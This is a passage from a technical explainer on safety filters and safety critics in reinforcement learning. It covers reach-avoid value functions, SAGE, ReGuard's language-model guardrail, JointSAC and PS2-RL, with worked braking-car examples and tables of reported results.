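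The observations and actions are text, but l comes from the world that the text describes. In the driving task, l is the smallest distance to an obstacle or the road edge. In the shopping task, l is the budget minus the cart's total, so a $62 cart with a $50 budget gives l = −12. If the cart starts over budget, the smallest l on its path stays negative even if the agent then removes enough items to meet the budget. The test avoided this by counting only the final total.

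In the driving task, the agent could steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows how often each guardrail reached the goal when it drove the whole way itself.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| HJ critic with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on the exact critic's verdicts | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Policy trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
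| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two policies trained on verdicts learned whether each individual action was safe. When the verdicts came from a critic that already accounted for long-term consequences, this worked about as well as the HJ training. When a language model gave the verdicts instead, success fell by nearly half. How well the verdicts account for long-term consequences seems to matter more than the fact that they are verdicts. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better without training.

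ReGuard's errors were mostly unsafe actions that it accepted. It accepted 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but rejected only 56% of those from which that policy failed. Discounting pushes the scores toward acceptance, and so would a critic that overestimates how well the recovery policy works.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a comparison guardrail on labels that recorded only whether the next step was a failure. It kept the failure rate low by stopping the simulation before a crash, but the agents reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped because the warnings came too late. The problem was predicting only one step ahead, not using labels in general, since SQRL's update would have carried the same labels back to earlier steps.

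The shopping test provides little evidence. ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, as did GPT-4o, while ReGuard's underlying model kept five before training. In a third test, ReGuard advised a language model that played a human driver, and successful drives rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so the result measures how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe action.

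All three tasks ran in simulators that returned the outcome of every step, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for agents have no such simulator. The margin was also easy to compute from prices and positions. A leaked password has no comparable number, so a guardrail against leaks would have to learn its margin from examples, as the robot with the sweets did.

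## How is the learned value used to stop unsafe actions, and what guarantee is left?

A safety filter compares the safety critic's score for each proposed action with a threshold ε. In SAGE, Chen and colleagues' racing system, the car executes the task policy's action u if its score Q(x,u) is at least ε, and the safety actor's action otherwise.

Suppose the braking car is 10 m from the wall and must commit to one action for half a second. At 6 m/s, an exact critic scores coasting at 3.4 m, so with ε = 0 the task policy may coast. At 8 m/s, coasting scores −0.4 m, so the filter brakes instead.

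The check takes one evaluation of a network, which matters in the racing simulator because the simulation keeps running while the car computes. The rule doesn't depend on the task policy, so a developer can replace that policy and keep the filter.

### Why the threshold is above zero

If the learned values were exact, a margin of ε = 0 would be enough. SAGE uses 3.0 m to cover the length of the car. The controller computed from a simple vehicle model uses 4.2 m, which also allows for errors in that model. Chen and colleagues expected the learned critic to need a smaller margin than this controller. But when the car drives straight at an obstacle, its length takes up the full 3.0 m, leaving no room for errors in the critic.

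The model-based controller also checked only the value of the current state, not the score of the proposed action, so its threshold had to leave enough margin for anything the driver might do before the next check.

A higher threshold restricts the task policy more. For the braking car at 10 m, no action meets a threshold of 3.0 m once the speed exceeds 8.4 m/s, and raising the threshold to 4.2 m lowers that limit to 7.6 m/s. The car could actually stop from 10 m/s.

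### What an exact value guarantees

If the critic outputs the exact undiscounted value, the safety actor always picks the best action, and the agent starts in a safe state, then with ε = 0 the agent never fails, whatever the task policy proposes. When the filter accepts an action, the next state has a value of at least 0, so it is safe. When the filter rejects an action, the safety actor can still reach a safe state, because the current state is safe. The same argument applies at every later step.

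This argument fails when a neural network estimates the value, because accepting one unsafe action can put the agent in a state where failure is unavoidable. A low average error doesn't rule this out, since the argument holds only if every decision is right.

Even a known limit on the critic's error would not guarantee that interventions are safe. If the critic is never wrong by more than 10 cm, a threshold of 10 cm ensures that every accepted action is safe. But after a rejection, the safety actor relies on the same critic, and the action with the highest learned score may be 20 cm worse than the best one. The safety value could therefore fall by 20 cm at every step of an intervention, or 10 m in one second at 50 steps per second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE loses the hard guarantee and call for ways to measure the approximation error and restore the guarantee.

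### Reaching a target without failing

If a simulator is available, the filter can test an action before the agent takes it. However, a simulation has to end, and a car that hasn't crashed after ten seconds may still crash later. The simulation can stop early if the car reaches a state that is known to be safe, such as standing still away from traffic.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the HJ update to problems of this form, where the agent must reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way. Let m(x) be a target margin that is positive inside the target set and negative outside it. With signs reversed to match the convention here, the undiscounted equation is

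V(x) = min{ l(x), max{ m(x), max over u of V(x′) } }

The inner max lets the agent count the target as reached now or continue towards it. The outer min makes the value negative if the agent has failed. Like the undiscounted safety equation, this one isn't a contraction, so Hsu and colleagues add a discount:

V(x) ← (1 − γ) min{ l(x), m(x) } + γ min{ l(x), max{ m(x), max over u of V(x′) } }

With probability 1 − γ the episode ends immediately, and the agent then succeeds only if it is already in the target set. This lowers the values, whereas discounting in the HJ update raises them. Suppose an agent moves through five states with target margins −4, −3, −2, −1 and 1, and l(x) is always 2. The true value of every state is 1 because the agent always reaches the target. At γ = 0.9, the discounted values are −0.25, 0.17, 0.52, 0.80 and 1, so the first state counts as a failure even though the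 agent would succeed from there.

Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any γ below 1, success is possible from every state the exact solution accepts. As γ approaches 1, the set of accepted states grows towards the full set of states from which success is possible.

The learned value does not account for what happens after the agent reaches the target. In one test, a simulated lunar lander had to reach a rectangle defined only by position, so flying through it at high speed counted as a success even if the lander crashed afterwards. Lasting safety is guaranteed only if the agent can remain in the target set.

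### Treating the learned policy as an untrusted proposal

Hsu and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with what the learned policy did in the simulator. A false success is a state from which the critic predicted success but the policy failed. A false failure is the reverse.

| Task | Quantities in the state | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that turns quickly | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
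| Car that turns slowly | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacking car against defending car | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

In the first two tasks, a car at constant speed had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. Exact discounted values would never predict success where it is impossible, so the false predictions of success come from the network and the policy derived from it. A filter that relied on this network would accept some actions that lead to failure.

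Hsu and colleagues' filter therefore uses the learned policy, which they call an "untrusted oracle", only to propose how to recover.

1. The agent starts in a state from which a simulation has shown that the learned policy reaches the target safely.
2. The task policy proposes an action.
3. The simulator applies this action and then follows the learned policy.
4. If the simulated agent reaches the target without failing, the real agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the learned policy, which has already passed the check from the current state.

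The safety argument no longer depends on the critic being accurate. If the learned policy is poor, more simulations fail and the filter intervenes more often, but the agent always has a recovery that worked in simulation.

For the two cars that had to reach the inner circle, the false-success rate fell to 0. The method guarantees this result because the check and the test use the same simulator. The false-failure rates were 4.8% and 2.5%, presumably from states where a better policy would have succeeded.

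The check needs an accurate simulator while the agent is running, or at least a known bound on the simulator's error. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, a stop can pass the check even though the real car can't make it. Many developers use the HJ update because they have no good model of the machine. The filter also needs the current state and must finish the simulation before the next action is due. But simulating one path takes far less computation than solving for values on a grid, so the check remains feasible with many more state quantities.

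The check is harder when there is an opponent, because one simulation against a learned opponent doesn't show that the agent is safe against every opponent. In the two-car game, Hsu and colleagues sampled states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, then searched through 59,049 action sequences for the defender. They found a successful defence for 33% of the sampled states.

### Switching too late

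A filter that checks only the current state can also intervene too late. The exact continuous-time value guarantees safety if the filter can switch at the instant the value reaches zero, but a real controller acts at intervals. If the filter checks every half second, it lets the car 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s start coasting because the value is still positive. By the next check, the crash is unavoidable.

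*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) enlarges the unsafe set to include every state from which the worst action could reach it within one control interval. The filter switches when the agent enters the enlarged set. If the braking car can only coast or brake, coasting for half a second lowers its value by 4 m at 8 m/s but by 1 m at 2 m/s. The enlarged set thus acts like a threshold that depends on speed, while a fixed ε has to be large enough for the highest speed.

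A critic that scores actions already accounts for the next step if it was trained with the same control interval. It can also be less restrictive because it evaluates the proposed action rather than the worst one.

Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot that drove at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. The task controller ignored the obstacles, so only the filter could prevent collisions. The model and the robot's position estimate were exact. Each table entry covers 100 runs.

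| Control interval | Safe runs, original set | Safe runs, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

Earlier switching prevented most collisions, but many runs still failed. Borquez proves that the enlarged set keeps the robot safe, assuming the safe controller can always keep it out of the original unsafe set after taking over. That assumption relies on a value function for continuous control, but the robot had to hold each turn for a full interval. Borquez accepts that the method therefore gives no full guarantee. Grid errors may also have contributed to the failures, since the robot typically entered the obstacles by less than the 2 cm grid spacing.

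Longer intervals gave better results with the enlarged set. Borquez suggests this is because the set grows with the interval and allows for worst-case control inputs, while the actual task controller merely ignored safety.

### Switching too abruptly

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* raises a different objection, that a task policy that does not account for safety may keep pushing towards the boundary while the filter keeps pushing it back, which makes the motion jittery. In the car example, the task policy accelerates, the filter brakes hard, and the task policy accelerates again as soon as the score recovers. This is unpleasant for a passenger and can be dangerous, as the spins caused by SAGE's model-based comparison controller showed.

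Enlarging the unsafe set makes the filter brake earlier, but it doesn't solve this problem because the filter still switches between two policies with conflicting objectives. Borquez measured collisions but not how smoothly the robot moved.

The alternative is to train one policy that knows about both aims. In the joint operator of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, the safety value limits how much credit an action can get for future reward. Without disturbances, the update is

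Q(x,u) ← (1 − γ) min{ r, K l(x) } + γ min{ r + max over u′ of Q(x′,u′), Q_S(x,u) }

where r is the reward, Q_S is the safety critic for the agent's current policy, and K is a positive number that multiplies the margins in both places. The agent takes the action with the highest Q.

Suppose γ is close to 1, so the first term hardly matters. Overtaking a lorry would earn a total reward of 50 but has a safety value of −2, while staying behind would earn 30 and has a safety value of 40. The joint scores are about −2 and 30, so the agent stays behind. Scores for earlier states include this limit, so the agent can learn to avoid approaching the danger.

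The limit can also hide differences in reward. If staying behind had a safety value of only 5, its score would be 5, however much reward it promised. Multiplying the margins by a large K prevents this without changing which states are safe. The paper derives a sufficient value:

K = (2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ)

Here R is the largest reward per step, and δ is the smallest unscaled safety value that any of the safe policies considered has in the safe set. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, K has to be 1,010. If δ is 0, the theorem doesn't guarantee the best reward for any finite K. Large values of K can make training numerically unstable, so in practice the researchers tune K as high as training allows.

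### Two learning speeds

The joint critic determines the policy, the safety critic evaluates that policy, and those safety scores then change the joint critic. Each update is a contraction if the other critic stays fixed, but the combination might not be. A tiny change in Q can change which action is best, and the new policy's safety value may be very different.

The researchers therefore use a much larger learning rate for the safety critic than for the joint critic, and the ratio between them grows without limit as training continues. The policy hardly changes while the safety critic learns to evaluate it, so the joint critic can learn from nearly correct safety values.

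The convergence theorem covers finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, with a separate score for each combination. Under its assumptions, the scores approach those of a policy that never leaves the safe set and earns the highest reward possible within it. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the joint scores eventually stay close to a set of scores whose policies are already safe. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches that point from an arbitrary start.

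The theorem also assumes that, for every action that can take the system out of the safe set, the safety critic's score is clearly negative for at least one disturbance that would cause the exit. Discounting can break this assumption because it can make the value of an unsafe state positive. The theorem does not guarantee safety during training.

For continuous tasks, the researchers replaced the table with neural networks and called the result JointSAC. They tested it for 1,500 episodes on each of eleven simulated tasks, mostly walking and running, while a learned opponent disturbed the robot. Each cell in the table below gives the average reward, then the average safety cost per episode.

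| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | SAC with an adjustable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker with a speed limit (v0) | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 462 / 0.76 |
| Ant with a speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0.00 | 1,000 / 0.00 | 1,000 / 0.00 |

JointSAC's average cost rounded to 0.00 on seven of the eleven tasks and never exceeded 0.03. Average cost is not a violation rate, but if every violation adds at least 1 to an episode's cost, an average of 0.03 means that at most 3% of episodes contained a violation.

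JointSAC earned more reward than the safety filter on ten tasks, often two or three times as much. It wasn't always safer, since the filter had no recorded violations on Hopper. The experiments support learning the task and safety together to get more reward at a similar level of safety, but reward and cost don't show whether the robots moved more smoothly. A developer also has to retrain a joint policy when the task changes, but can reuse a separate filter.

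### A guarantee that starts from a small certified region

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) claim a stronger guarantee for a method called PS2-RL. Like Hsu and colleagues, they simulate a learned recovery policy, but they require the recovery to end in a small region that they have proved safe. Within this region, a simple linear controller keeps the machine near a steady state, such as level flight.

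The recovery policy learns from a label-like signal rather than from distances. Its value is β^N if it reaches the certified region in N steps without failing, where β is a discount factor below 1, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore learns to recover as quickly as possible. It does not need to be certified, because the filter simulates where it leads.

The filter executes the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies a set of limits on how fast the safety margins may shrink. It therefore intervenes more strongly as the danger increases, instead of switching abruptly to the recovery policy. A simple limit would let the safety value V fall by at most V metres per second. At 8 m/s and 20 m from the wall, the braking car has a value of 13.6 m. Coasting lowers it by 8 m per second, which is within the limit. At 10 m the value is 3.6 m, and the car must brake at 2.75 m/s² or more, about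 half of its full braking. Yun and colleagues apply such limits along the whole simulated recovery path and also require the path to end in the certified region.

They prove that this filter keeps any task policy safe, even an untrained one, under these conditions:

- The machine moves deterministically, and the filter knows its equations of motion exactly. The action must enter these equations linearly.
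- The machine starts in a state from which the recovery policy reaches the certified region in time.
- The controller acts often enough, and the motion changes smoothly enough, for safety at the control steps to imply safety between them.

The tests of PS2-RL used a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone tried to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. All 10,000 test episodes of each task were safe. This agrees with the theorem, but the simulations satisfied its assumptions, so they don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

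Learning the recovery policy mainly improved performance. In the drone task, the learned policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed policy. The average position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m because the drone could safely fly closer to the ceiling.

Training the task policy with the filter in place also improved tracking. When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training, every drone episode was safe, but tracking errors were 41–45% higher. When they trained the policy with the filter and then removed it, none of the episodes were safe. A policy trained with the filter can therefore depend on it completely for safety.

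Model predictive shielding, an earlier method that simulates a recovery before it accepts an action, kept 97.8% of the episodes safe in the lane-keeping task. So checking recoveries by simulation isn't always enough to prevent failures when the controller acts only at intervals.

PS2-RL could also work with a simulator that provides derivatives instead of explicit equations, but Yun and colleagues leave this to future work, along with uncertain motion, safety limits based on camera images, and tests on real machines. They argue that a formal guarantee is generally impossible without prior knowledge of how the machine moves.
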